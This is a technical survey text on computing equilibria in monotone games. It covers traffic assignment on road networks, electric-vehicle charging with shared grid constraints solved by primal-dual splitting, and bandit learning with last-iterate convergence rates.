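Smith (1983), in *The existence and calculation of traffic equilibria*, found an algorithm for travel times that are only monotone and continuously differentiable, subject to a boundary condition. It steadily reduces a measure of how far the traffic is from equilibrium. In the version that Boyles and colleagues describe, let y be any assignment that sends all traffic between each origin and destination along one route. Let w(y) be the total time that switching from x to y would save at current travel times, or zero if it would save none.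 The measure V is the sum of w(y)² over all such y, and the flow moves in the direction

d = Σ w(y)(y − x)/W, where W = Σ w(y).

If s measures how far the flow has moved along d, differentiating V gives

dV/ds = −2V − 2W⟨d, Dt d⟩,

where Dt is the Jacobian of the travel times. Monotonicity makes the last term at most zero, so V falls at least as fast as e^(−2s). A network has far too many assignments y to list. A method called simplicial decomposition therefore keeps only those it has already found, approaches an equilibrium among their mixtures and then adds the assignment that is best at the new travel times.

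| Method | Work in each round | Condition that guarantees convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Frank–Wolfe | shortest paths, then a line search | symmetric and monotone |
| Projection | nearest feasible flow | strongly monotone and Lipschitz, short steps |
| Diagonalisation | one problem without interactions | cross-effects weak relative to own effects |
| Smith's direction | weighted average of assignments | monotone, differentiable, boundary condition |
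| Extragradient | two projections | monotone and Lipschitz, short steps |

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Patil reports that Mahmassani and Mouskos ran diagonalisation on three networks in 1988, including the Texas highway network, and that it converged even though the networks violated Dafermos's conditions.

### Results on city networks

Researchers compare algorithms on a shared set of networks, the smallest of which is Sioux Falls, with 24 nodes and 76 links. They usually measure accuracy by the relative gap, which is the total time drivers would save if they all took the quickest routes at current travel times, divided by the total time those routes would take. This total saving is the largest violation of the variational inequality.

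Patil tested three algorithms on Sioux Falls. Frank–Wolfe and a variant with fixed step sizes performed about equally, and gradient projection did better than both. Gradient projection takes two routes for the same trip and shifts traffic from the slower to the quicker one. The amount it shifts is the difference in travel times divided by the rate at which that difference shrinks per unit of traffic moved. In the first two-road example that rate is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so with all traffic on road 1 and a difference of 15, the method moves 5 units and reaches the equilibrium in one step. In the example with three equilibria the rate is 2 + 2 − 5 − 5 = −6, so shifting traffic widens the difference.

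The next table shows Patil's results for gradient projection when the traffic on each link also affects one other link, as on two-way roads. The effects are symmetric.

| Network | Nodes | Links | Trips | Error in total time, gap 10⁻⁴ | Links off by over 1%, gap 10⁻⁴ | Links off by over 1%, gap 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 24 | 76 | 360,600 | 0.89% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Chicago, sketch | 933 | 2,950 | 1,260,907 | 0.89% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
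| Chicago, regional | 12,982 | 39,018 | 1,360,427 | 1.24% | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| Philadelphia | 13,389 | 40,003 | 18,503,872 | 1.62% | 7.5% | 1.3% |

The errors in the flows are much larger than the gap. This can happen because strong monotonicity bounds only the squared distance to equilibrium, by the absolute saving divided by μ. A planner comparing two road projects with similar effects therefore needs a very small gap.

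Patil also found that interactions usually made convergence faster. Convergence was only slightly slower with asymmetric interactions than with symmetric ones, although no theorem covers gradient projection in the asymmetric case. But Patil gave each link's own flow the largest weight in these experiments to avoid multiple equilibria, so the results provide little evidence about traffic with strong cross-effects.

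Large networks can still be difficult to solve when the model is more complex. *Bicriteria Traffic Assignment* (2026) compares methods for drivers who weigh two criteria, such as time and money. On the Chicago regional and Philadelphia networks, one older method did not finish even its initial assignment within six hours.

### What breaks monotonicity on real roads

Priority rules are the clearest cause. Suppose traffic on a side road must wait for gaps in the traffic on a main road. Let the main road's travel time rise at rate a with its own flow and not depend on the side road's flow. Let the side road's travel time rise at rate d with its own flow and at rate b with the main road's flow. The Jacobian of these travel times has a positive semidefinite symmetric part only if b² ≤ 4ad. When the main road flows freely, a is close to zero and even a small b violates the condition. Rosen's weights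 cannot repair this if drivers can choose between the two roads, because the feasible set is then not a product of separate sets for each road.

Ugirumurera and colleagues describe two more one-sided effects. Drivers who turn left across oncoming traffic wait for it but don't delay it. A queue that backs up through a junction blocks the crossing road, but an extra car on the crossing road doesn't affect the queue. Boyles and colleagues add that trucks probably delay cars more than cars delay trucks. Such effects always rule out a potential on the full space of flows, but they break monotonicity only when they are strong compared with each flow's effect on its own travel time.

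How a model divides delay at a junction also matters. Patil considers a merge where two roads feed a third with capacity u. In one standard model, once the total flow exceeds u, both roads have the same extra delay, (x₁ + x₂)/u − 1 in suitable units. All four entries of the Jacobian are then 1/u, so the Jacobian is symmetric and the delay function is monotone, though not strictly monotone.

Boyles and colleagues analyze an example with a priority rule instead. Each hour 1,800 vehicles choose between a main road that always takes 300 seconds and a shorter one that takes 120 seconds when empty but where drivers must give way to main-road traffic. A driver on the shorter road needs a gap of at least 4 seconds, and each further car that uses the same gap needs another 2. There are three equilibria, with 0, 362 and 892 vehicles on the main road, and the first and last are stable. In the first,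 everyone takes the shorter road and arrives in 182 seconds, while in the other two every trip takes 300 seconds. A small improvement to the main road would shorten trips at the equilibria where drivers use it, but would change nothing at the one where it is empty.

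## Charging electric vehicles: players who share a constraint

Electric cars that plug in overnight compete for the same cheap hours. Because the grid can deliver only so much power at once, the power one car may draw at 3 a.m. depends on how much the others are drawing. In the earlier games, other players could affect the payoff from an action but not whether it was allowed. Games with a shared limit usually have many equilibria, even if the operator is strongly monotone. The usual way to select one is to charge every car the same price for scarce capacity. With that price, the cars can also compute the equilibrium without sending all their data to one computer.

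### The charging game

*Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* models M vehicles charging over 24 hours. Vehicle i chooses a schedule xᵢ, where xᵢₜ is the power it draws in hour t. This power cannot be negative or exceed the vehicle's limit for that hour, and the total over the 24 hours must cover what the driver needs. The average charging power per vehicle in hour t is σₜ. The electricity price pₜ(σₜ) rises with this average and also depends on the region's other electricity use. Each vehicle's cost is its electricity bill, Σₜ pₜ(σₜ)xᵢₜ. The grid limits the average charging power, so σₜ ≤ Kₜ in every hour.

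A game is called aggregative if the other players affect a player's cost only through an average or a total. The Cournot market was one. If the charging price is linear in σₜ with slope 1, the Jacobian for each hour is the Cournot matrix divided by M, with eigenvalues 1/M and 1 + 1/M. For 100 vehicles, μ is therefore 0.01 and L is 1.01. Drivers who ignore their own influence on the price, as in Wardrop's traffic model, lose even this small μ. Their operator is simply the list of prices, repeated for each vehicle, and

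⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ = M⟨p(σ(x)) − p(σ(y)), σ(x) − σ(y)⟩.

The right-hand side is never negative if prices rise with load, but it is zero whenever two profiles have the same average load. Large charging games are therefore monotone, but they are either not strongly monotone or strongly monotone with only a small constant.

### One cap, many equilibria

In a generalised Nash equilibrium, the players' actions satisfy all the constraints, and no player can lower their own cost by switching to another action the constraints allow while the others' actions stay fixed.

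Suppose two players have costs ½(xᵢ − 1)², so each would like one unit, but x₁ + x₂ may not exceed 1 and neither amount may be negative. If player 2 takes x₂, player 1 does best by taking the rest, 1 − x₂. The same holds for player 2, so every point on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a generalised equilibrium, even though F(x) = (x₁ − 1, x₂ − 1) is strongly monotone with μ = 1.

The variational inequality on the joint set has only one solution, (½, ½). F points from (1, 1) to x, so the solution is the permitted point nearest to (1, 1). Solutions of the inequality on the joint set are called variational equilibria. Each is a generalised equilibrium, because a permitted change by one player alone stays inside the joint set. But some generalised equilibria, such as (0.8, 0.2), are not variational. At that point F is (−0.2, −0.8), and its inner product with the move to (½, ½) is −0.18,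 which violates the inequality. Neither player can make that move alone, because player 1 has to give up 0.3 units so that player 2 can have them.

The midpoint is the only equilibrium at which both players have the same shadow price. A player's shadow price λᵢ is the rate at which their cost would fall if the cap were loosened for them. Here λᵢ = 1 − xᵢ, so the shadow prices are both ½ at (½, ½), but 0.2 and 0.8 at (0.8, 0.2). More generally, for caps that are linear in the actions and under a mild regularity condition, Belgioioso and Grammatico (2020), in *Semi-decentralized generalized Nash equilibrium seeking in monotone aggregative games*, show that the variational equilibria are exactly the generalised equilibria at which the same list of shadow prices fits every player.

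### Are equal prices a reason to choose that point?

Rosen considered games with shared constraints in 1965, using the weights rᵢ from the first section. A normalised equilibrium solves the variational inequality in which each player's gradient is multiplied by rᵢ. This makes the products rᵢλᵢ equal, rather than the prices λᵢ. In the example, the solution is x₁ = r₁/(r₁ + r₂), so positive weights can give any point on the line except its two ends.

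When players share a constraint, rescaling one player's cost moves the variational equilibrium. If player 2 states the same cost in a unit a quarter the size, its numerical value quadruples and the equilibrium moves from (½, ½) to (0.2, 0.8), although nobody's preferences have changed. Equal prices are therefore meaningful only if all costs are in a common unit, as electricity bills are.

*Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* justifies equal weights on the grounds that every vehicle contributes equally to the average load. Li, Pavel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Discrete-Time Primal-Dual Algorithm for Distributed GNE Seeking*, interpret a common price as the absence of price discrimination. More practically, a grid operator can produce the equal-weight equilibrium by charging for capacity. With a charge of ½ per unit, each player in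 the example minimises ½(xᵢ − 1)² + ½xᵢ and chooses ½, even without a cap. To reach (0.8, 0.2), the operator would have to charge the two players different prices.

When prices are equal, players also cannot profit by trading capacity. At (0.8, 0.2), player 2 would pay up to 0.8 per unit for a little more capacity, and player 1 would sell it for anything above 0.2. The same reasoning holds exactly for drivers who ignore their own influence on the electricity price, because a trade within one hour leaves the average load unchanged.

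Players need not reach the midpoint by themselves. If the first car to plug in takes all the capacity, the result (1, 0) is also an equilibrium, because neither driver can improve on it alone. Equal prices also don't imply proportional cuts. If player 2 wants only half a unit, with cost ½(x₂ − ½)², the variational equilibrium is (¾, ¼) at a price of ¼. Both players give up a quarter of a unit, which is 25% of what player 1 wanted and 50% of what player 2 wanted. Equal prices are a good reason to select the variational equilibrium if the operator charges for capacity and drivers can trade it, but they are little more than a convention if the operator gives capacity away for free.

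### Adding the price as a variable

Gradient play on the joint set would require a projection that involves all the vehicles' limits and needs at once. Treating the price as an unknown avoids this. Write the shared constraints as Ax ≤ b. In the charging game, A adds up the load in each hour and b is M times the cap. The enlarged operator is

T(x, λ) = (F(x) + Aᵀλ, b − Ax),

with each xᵢ in the player's own set and λ ≥ 0. These sets form a product again, so the projection splits into one small problem per vehicle. The second block describes a coordinator who raises the price in hours when load exceeds the cap and lowers it, at most to zero, when there is room to spare. A pair (x, λ) solves the enlarged inequality exactly when x is a variational equilibrium and λ is its common price.

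T is monotone whenever F is. For two pairs (x, λ) and (y, ν), the inner product of the difference in T with the difference in the variables is

⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ + ⟨Aᵀ(λ − ν), x − y⟩ − ⟨A(x − y), λ − ν⟩,

and the last two terms cancel. But T is never strongly monotone, because with x = y the whole expression is zero however far apart the prices are. Price and load chase each other as the two players do in matching pennies: a high price lowers the load, and a low load then lowers the price. In the two-player example, the strong monotonicity of F damps this motion, and plain gradient steps in x and λ converge near the equilibrium for step sizes below ½. If the players' costs were linear, there would be no damping and the steps would spiral outward.

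### Operator splitting

Operator splitting breaks T and the constraints into parts, then uses an ordinary gradient step for some parts and the implicit step from the matching pennies example for the others. Here the ordinary (forward) step is applied to F, and the implicit (backward) step is applied to the constraints and the link between load and price.

The difficulty is that the backward step ties every vehicle's new schedule to the new price. A change in how distance is measured removes the tie. Replace the usual squared length by the quadratic form of the matrix

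Φ = [ I/α, −Aᵀ ; −A, I/β ],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The first row of the backward step then contains −Aᵀ(λ⁺ − λ) + Aᵀλ⁺, which is just Aᵀλ. The new price λ⁺ has dropped out, and the two updates can run one after the other:

x⁺ = Π(x − α(F(x) + Aᵀλ)),

λ⁺ = max{0, λ + β(2Ax⁺ − Ax − b)}.

The factor 2 comes from the same cancellation. The price responds to the load that would result if the vehicles repeated their last change. Belgioioso and Grammatico call the amount by which this load exceeds the cap the "reflected violation".

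This forward–backward method converges to a variational equilibrium if one exists, F is cocoercive with some constant γ, and the steps are short enough. If Aᵢ is vehicle i's part of A and δ > 1/(2γ), vehicle i can use any step up to 1/(‖Aᵢ‖ + δ), and the price update can use any step up to 1/(Σ‖Aᵢ‖ + δ). *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* proves that the same updates converge under strong monotonicity, with a single step size for all updates. For 100 vehicles and a linear price of slope 1, the single-step rule permits steps up to about 0.0097, because μ is small. The operator is symmetric in this case, so γ is 1/L, and the cocoercivity rule permits vehicle steps up to 0.66.

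### Who sends what to whom

One round of the forward–backward method for charging goes as follows.

1. The coordinator broadcasts two lists of 24 numbers, the average load and the capacity price for each hour.
2. Each vehicle computes the gradient of its own bill, adds the capacity prices, takes a step against the sum, and projects the result onto its own set of permitted schedules.
3. Each vehicle sends its new schedule to the coordinator, which needs only the total.
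4. The coordinator doubles the new load, subtracts the old load and the cap, and changes each hour's price in proportion to the result. It sets negative prices to zero.

No vehicle reveals its battery limits or its driver's needs, and the broadcast is the same length for ten vehicles as for a million. If a cap applies only to the vehicles behind one transformer, only those vehicles include the cap's price in step 2.

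The next table shows the method applied to the two-player example. With δ = 1, the step size is ½ for each player and ⅓ for the price. Play starts at (1, 0), where player 1 has all the capacity.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.583 | 1.417 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 0.694 | 0.569 | 1.264 | 0.481 |
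| 5 | 0.556 | 0.525 | 1.081 | 0.498 |
| 10 | 0.502 | 0.501 | 1.003 | 0.500 |

The starting point is already a generalised equilibrium, but the method moves away from it because the two players' shadow prices differ. Along the way, the total exceeds the cap by up to half. The cars must therefore finish exchanging messages before they start charging, or the operator must keep some capacity in reserve.

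### Simulated fleets

*Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* simulates 100 vehicles with random needs and charging windows. The price grows with the square root of total load, and a cap limits charging to 0.55 kW per vehicle in each of the 24 hours. Without the cap, the cars would fill the night-time dip in demand until total load was constant, but the cap binds in the middle of the night.

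A car that charges in several hours without hitting its own limits must have the same marginal cost in all of them, including the capacity price. This is Wardrop's condition with hours in place of routes. The capacity prices are unique if one car charges strictly between its limits in every capped hour and in at least one uncapped hour. Since the capacity price is zero in the uncapped hour, the price in each capped hour must equal the car's marginal cost in the uncapped hour minus its marginal cost in the capped hour before the capacity price is added.

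Belgioioso and Grammatico measured how many rounds such a computation takes by simulating fleets of 50 to 200 vehicles with 24 shared constraints, again with a cap of 0.55 kW per vehicle. With a linear price, quadratic battery costs and identical vehicles, their fastest methods came within a relative distance of 10⁻⁶ of the equilibrium in fewer than 50 rounds, whatever the size of the fleet. These methods use an implicit step with a matrix Φ chosen so that the vehicles' effects on one another also cancel, then extrapolate beyond the computed point. Even without extrapolation, the implicit step needed less than half as many rounds as the forward–backward method. Fleets with varied battery costs needed more rounds.

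The same technique works for caps on roads. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* simulates 60 drivers in the German city of Oldenburg and limits one road to 3% of them, when 10% would otherwise use it. The queuing time on that road falls from 7.28 to 1.42 minutes, but queues grow along the alternative route.

### Dropping strong monotonicity

If F is monotone but not cocoercive, the forward–backward method may fail to converge. Belgioioso and Grammatico compare several replacements. Tikhonov regularisation adds a small strongly monotone term that fades over time, but the step sizes must shrink even faster than this term, which makes the method slow. A proximal point method keeps its step sizes fixed but must solve a game without the cap in every round. The forward–backward–forward method is a version of the two-gradient method of Briceño-Arias and Combettes,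 so the vehicles and the coordinator must exchange messages twice per round.

Their own proposal, forward–reflected–backward, replaces F(x) in the vehicles' update by 2F(x) − F(x₋), where x₋ is the previous profile. The optimistic gradient method uses the same correction, so each round needs only one exchange. They prove that the method converges whenever F is monotone and Lipschitz and a variational equilibrium exists. However, it requires a shorter step because δ must now exceed 2L. In the example with 100 vehicles, this lowers the limit from 0.66 to 0.33.

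| Method | Condition on F | Exchanges per round | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward–backward | cocoercive | 1 | fixed |
| Tikhonov regularisation | monotone | 1 | shrinking |
| Proximal point with inner game | monotone | many | fixed |
| Forward–backward–forward | monotone, Lipschitz | 2 | fixed |
| Forward–reflected–backward | monotone, Lipschitz | 1 | fixed |

The last two methods were tested on ten random fleets of each size, with drivers who ignore their own influence on a nonlinear price. On average, forward–reflected–backward needed at most a fifth as many rounds as the other method, and so at most a tenth as many exchanges.

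### Working without a coordinator

Without a trusted coordinator, players can exchange messages with their neighbours in a network. In *A distributed algorithm for average aggregative games with coupling constraints* (Parise, Gentile and Lygeros, 2017), each player keeps its own copy of the capacity price and an estimate of the average action, and exchanges both with its neighbours a fixed number of times per round. The method reaches only an approximate equilibrium, but more exchanges per round make the error as small as desired. *A distributed primal-dual algorithm for computation of generalized Nash equilibria* (2017) uses operator splitting to reach an exact variational equilibrium with fixed step sizes, and tests the method on Cournot markets with limited capacity.

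Li and colleagues prove that plain gradient steps, without the reflected term, converge from every starting point in strongly monotone games with linear shared constraints, if the fixed step is small enough. With curved constraints, they can fail to converge. In the paper's example, ten players have the Cournot matrix as their Jacobian and share the constraint Σ(√(1 + xᵢ²) − 2) ≤ 0. The equilibrium is at zero. If every player starts at √3 with a price of 58 and a step of 0.05, the constraint holds with equality, so the price never changes, and all ten players jump between √3 and −√3 forever. A step of 0.02 converges from the same start, but can also fail if the starting price is higher. At a given price, a linear constraint only adds a constant to each gradient. The curvature of a curved constraint is multiplied by the price, so a high price makes the gradient change faster and requires a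 smaller step.

Most of these proofs for networks still assume strong monotonicity. *Fast Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Monotone Games* (2025) derives convergence rates for ordinary Nash equilibria when the game is merely monotone. *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in Non-Monotone Games with Quadratic Costs* (Tatarenko and Wey Hacker, 2025) does not require monotonicity, but it covers only games with quadratic costs in which each player has their own linear equality constraints that involve other players' actions. A distributed gradient method converges geometrically to a generalised equilibrium in these games because the problem satisfies a condition of Polyak–Łojasiewicz type.

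## A two-by-two game learned from payoffs alone

Most of the algorithms described so far need the gradient of each player's cost. A car can compute it from a published electricity price, and a player in matching pennies can compute it from the opponent's mixed strategy. But a firm that doesn't know its demand curve sees only what it earned from the output it chose. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler learns nothing about the machines they didn't play. Players in monotone games can still reach equilibrium with this feedback, but more slowly. In some 2×2 games, as one player approaches equilibrium, the other loses the information they need to find it.

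### Estimating a gradient from one payoff

In a matrix game, a player's gradient is the list of expected losses of their actions. Suppose the player chooses action a with probability p(a) and suffers a loss ℓ between 0 and 1. A standard estimate of the gradient is ℓ/p(a) for the action played and zero for all others. It is correct on average because dividing by p(a) offsets the probability p(a) of playing the action. But for an action played once in 100 rounds, the estimate is zero 99 times and as high as 100 once. Its expected square is of order 1/p(a), which grows without bound as p(a) approaches zero.

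With continuous actions, a player can perturb the action at random and see how the cost responds. In the method of Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2020), in *Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games*, each player draws an action x from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, observes the cost J, and uses the estimate

J(x − m)/σ².

If the cost rises with x, upward perturbations coincide with higher costs, and the estimate is positive on average. Its expected value is the gradient of a smoothed cost, the average of J over all players' perturbations. This gradient differs from the true one by order σ, and the variance of the estimate is of order 1/σ², so smaller perturbations reduce the bias but increase the noise. If the players could stay at one profile for N rounds and average their estimates, the error would be about σ + 1/(σ√N). This is smallest at σ = N^(−1/4),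 where the error is also of order N^(−1/4).

The noise can be large. At the equilibrium of the four-firm Cournot market, each firm's cost is about −392 and its gradient is zero. Smoothing causes no bias here because the cost is quadratic. But if all firms perturb their outputs by about one unit, a single gradient estimate has a standard deviation of about 390, and with perturbations of a tenth of a unit, about 3,900. Nearly all of the noise comes from the level of the cost, which gives no information about its slope. A firm could cancel the level by comparing its costs at two nearby outputs if its rivals kept their outputs fixed, but they also change their outputs as they learn.

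### Exact payoffs and sampled outcomes

The term bandit feedback covers two settings. In matching pennies, let x and y again be the players' leanings towards heads, so player 1's expected cost is xy. In one setting, player 1 chooses x and observes xy. In the other, both players toss coins with these leanings, and player 1 observes only a cost of +1 for a loss or −1 for a win, which averages xy. If player 2 keeps y fixed, two rounds with different values of x are enough to compute y exactly in the first setting. In the second, estimating y to within 0.01 takes roughly 10,000 rounds.

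*The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) studies sampled outcomes and points out that the exact version leaves out the randomness of ordinary bandit problems. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the exact version standard and the sampled one a variant. It notes that results for the two are not directly comparable, even when the rates are the same.

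### Why the last iterate is slower than the average

Fiegel and colleagues prove their lower bound with the following games, where each entry is the probability that player 1 pays player 2 one unit.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The players don't know ε, which lies between −1/12 and 1/12. In equilibrium, player 2 plays each column half the time, whatever ε is. Player 1 plays row 1 with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), which is above one half if ε is positive and below it if ε is negative. If player 1's probability is on the wrong side of one half, the exploitability gap is at least |ε|/2, so player 1 has to find out the sign of ε.

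Suppose player 2 plays column 1 with probability ½ + δ. Player 1's expected loss is then

½ + δ/3 − 2δε for row 1, and ½ − δ/3 for row 2.

The unknown ε appears only multiplied by δ. If player 2 plays the equilibrium strategy, δ is zero and both rows give player 1 an average loss of one half in every game of the family, so player 1 learns nothing about ε, however long they play.

When δ is small but not zero, player 1 learns slowly, because detecting a shift of size δε in the probability of a loss takes about 1/(δε)² rounds. If δ changes over time, player 1 can detect the sign of ε after T rounds only if ε² times the sum of δ² over those rounds is at least of order 1. If player 2 may stay far from equilibrium, the sum grows like T, and player 1 can detect an ε of order T^(−1/2).

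With last-iterate convergence, player 2 cannot stay far from equilibrium. Suppose an algorithm guarantees that the root mean square of the gap at round t is at most of order t^(−r) in every game of the family. When ε = 0, the gap is at least |δ|/3, so δ² is on average at most of order t^(−2r), and its sum up to round T is at most of order T^(1−2r). Player 1 therefore cannot detect an ε smaller than about T^(r−1/2). For an undetectable ε of this order, player 1 is on the wrong side of one half with substantial probability in at least one of the two games ε and −ε, and the gap there is of order T^(r−1/2). The guarantee requires this gap to be at most of order T^(−r), so r ≤ 1/4.

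Up to constant factors, player 1 could detect an ε of about 0.002 after a million rounds if player 2 always played the same column. If δ shrinks like t^(−1/4), the smallest detectable ε is about 0.022.

The average iterate is not subject to this limit because player 2's strategy can move far to either side of one half while its average stays close to one half. With standard bandit algorithms, each player's total regret over T rounds grows only like √T, so the regret per round and the gap of the average profile are both of order T^(−1/2).

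The exponent depends on how error is measured. If only the expected gap has to be small, player 2 can make large but rare deviations. If these occur with probability t^(−1/3), the expected gap is of order t^(−1/3) and the sum of δ² grows like T^(2/3), so player 1 can detect an ε of order T^(−1/3). This is the best possible rate for the expected gap. Rare deviations count more heavily in the root mean square, for which the best rate remains T^(−1/4).

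### What changes if players see each other's moves

The lower bound assumes that neither player's strategy depends on the columns player 2 has actually played. Player 2 would normally know them, but Fiegel and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because player 2's equilibrium strategy is the same in every game of the family. Knowing the columns would help player 1 a great deal. Even if δ is zero, the average loss in the rounds where row 1 meets column 1 is 2/3 − ε, so player 1 could estimate ε to within order T^(−1/2).

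A general algorithm that uses this information is harder to design than the example suggests. To find out whether a profile is good, the players have to try deviations from it, which may themselves be bad profiles. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games…* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a 3×3 game in which the profile (3, 3) has a gap of 2ε. The value of ε appears only in the entries (2, 3) and (3, 2), which both have gaps above 1 as pure profiles.

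Their algorithm works in epochs that double in length. At the start of each epoch, it estimates the payoff matrix from the previous epoch and solves the estimated game with a log-barrier penalty, a multiple of −Σ log p(a) that grows without limit as any probability goes to zero. The penalty keeps every action's probability positive while still letting bad actions have less. The last iterate converges at a rate of order t^(−1/2) with high probability, compared with only t^(−1/4) from mixing in some uniformly random play. With d actions per player, the bound is of order d²/√t. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) improves this to the optimal √(d/t), up to logarithms.

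### Algorithms that reach the bound

When moves are hidden, Fiegel and colleagues match their lower bound with two methods. The simpler one divides the rounds into exploration and exploitation. In an exploration round, both players take one step of a standard bandit algorithm. In all other rounds, they play the average of the strategies the algorithm has produced so far. If they explore in round t with probability t^(−1/2), they explore in about 2√T of the first T rounds, or roughly 2,000 in a million. The error of the averages is the inverse square root of this number, which is of order T^(−1/4). The exploration rounds also add an error of the same order to the root mean square of the gap.

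Both players must explore in the same rounds, so they need to share one random number at the start. They still have to compute averages, which last-iterate methods are meant to avoid, and they learn nothing from the exploitation rounds.

The second method uses the Kullback–Leibler penalty from the Stratego program, with weight τ and uniform play as the reference. After T rounds, noisy updates come within order 1/(τ√T) of the penalised equilibrium, whose gap in the original game is of order τ. The two errors balance at τ = T^(−1/4), which for a 2×2 game guarantees a root-mean-square gap of about 0.22 after a million rounds. But the players must choose T in advance, and the guarantee is weaker before round T. Restarting with longer horizons fixes this, but again requires a shared random number.

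*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements. With a log barrier, the probability p(a) of an action a changes by roughly ηp(a)² times the estimated loss, where η is the step size. Since the estimate is at most 1/p(a), one round changes p(a) by at most about a fraction η of its value. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty, one observation of a rare action can change its probability by a much larger factor.

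The step size shrinks like t^(−3/4) and the penalty like t^(−1/4). The proof tracks the size of the penalised operator instead of the distance to the penalised equilibrium, which keeps moving. In each round, the penalty reduces the squared size by a fraction of order 1/t, while noise adds an amount of order t^(−3/2). These effects balance when the squared size is of order t^(−1/2), so the gap is of order t^(−1/4), with high probability and up to logarithmic factors. The theorem's constants are large, but the paper conjectures that they are reasonable in practice. The same rate holds for game trees.

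*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) extends the rate to games that move between states, where the current actions affect both the payoff and the next state. The players know neither the payoffs nor the transition probabilities, so they estimate the value of each state while learning how to play in it. The penalty shrinks more slowly when these estimates lag behind. The best earlier rate under the same conditions was slightly slower than t^(−1/9). The result requires a single upper bound on the expected time to get from any state to any other, whatever fixed strategies the players use.

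### Convex strategy sets

The February 2026 result of Maiti and colleagues covers zero-sum games with cost xᵀAy, where x and y can come from any compact convex sets. Both players observe the exact cost. The method uses the running-average procedure from the section on hard instances, so in phase t each player stays close to the average x̄ of the first t strategies a private algorithm produced.

To estimate the gradient without moving far from x̄, the player uses x̄ in about half of the rounds and (1 − λ)x̄ + λz in the others, where z is a random test strategy and λ = 1/t². Let r and r′ be the payoffs in two such rounds. Then

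(r′ − (1 − λ)r)/λ

equals the payoff of z against the opponent's average strategy plus noise. The noise comes from the opponent's own small moves, which are also of order λ, so it stays bounded after the division by λ. If the players saw only sampled outcomes, the same division would multiply noise of order 1 by t².

Phase t lasts about t³ rounds, long enough to make the estimates accurate to order t^(−3/2). By the end of phase t, about t⁴ rounds have passed and the gap is of order 1/t, up to logarithmic factors. So after k rounds, the gap is of order k^(−1/4) with high probability. The 2×2 lower bound doesn't apply to exact payoffs, and Maiti and colleagues leave the best possible rate open.

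### Continuous games

*Bandit learning in concave N-person games* (Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos, 2018) combines one-point gradient estimates with gradient-type updates for games with continuous actions and many players. Its convergence result requires a strictly monotone operator, so it does not cover matching pennies.

In strongly monotone games, the smoothed game has an equilibrium within order σ of the true one, so the bias contributes order σ² to the squared error. With steps of order 1/t, noise of variance 1/σ² contributes order 1/(tσ²). The total is smallest at σ = t^(−1/4), which gives a squared error of order t^(−1/2). An early bound was only t^(−1/3). Drusvyatskiy, Fazel and Ratliff proved the better rate in 2022 by treating the method as noisy gradient play in a slightly perturbed game. Ba, Lin and co-authors reach the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, with a different method.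 No method can improve on that order for strongly monotone games in general.

Merely monotone games need a correction for the outward spiral. The extragradient method would require all players to coordinate a trial step, which is difficult if they see only payoffs. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2019) instead adds a small pull towards the origin to each player's estimated gradient. This is the Tikhonov regularisation mentioned for the charging game, and it fades slowly enough that its total over all steps is infinite. The players' mean actions then converge to an equilibrium with probability 1.

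In the 2019 version, players could try actions outside their permitted sets while learning. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour fixed this in 2020 by keeping the means a small distance inside the boundary and projecting any perturbed action that still falls outside. One permitted schedule uses steps of order t^(−0.76), perturbations of order t^(−0.25), a margin of order t^(−0.24) and a pull of order t^(−0.14). The perturbations must shrink faster than the margin so that they rarely cross the boundary. The theorem gives no rate for the distance to equilibrium. In 2024, Dong and co-authors proved a rate of T^(−1/8) for smooth monotone games, according to Fiegel and colleagues.

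### Noisy gradients

Players who observe a gradient with random errors have an easier problem, because the noise does not grow as they reduce their experimentation. Kim and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, use one noisy gradient per round, with a pull towards the starting point:

zₜ₊₁ = Π((1 − βₜ)zₜ + βₜz₀ − ηₜGₜ).

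Here Gₜ is the noisy value of F(zₜ), βₜ is of order 1/t and ηₜ is of order t^(−3/4). Without noise, anchoring with step η gives an error of order 1/(ηt), which is t^(−1/4) for these steps. Because of the anchor's pull, only noise from about the last t rounds still matters, and noise of size η per round adds up over those rounds to about η√t, which is also t^(−1/4). The last iterate therefore has an expected gap of order t^(−1/4) in every monotone Lipschitz game with bounded strategy sets, and players need not know in advance how long they will play. Under constraints, two other methods from 2026 had reached this rate only when the number of rounds was known in advance, and t^(−1/5) when it was not.

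Kim and Alacaoglu improve the rate to t^(−1/2) if the algorithm can evaluate two profiles with the same random error. A computer that samples rows of a known matrix can do this, but players who learn by playing generally cannot.

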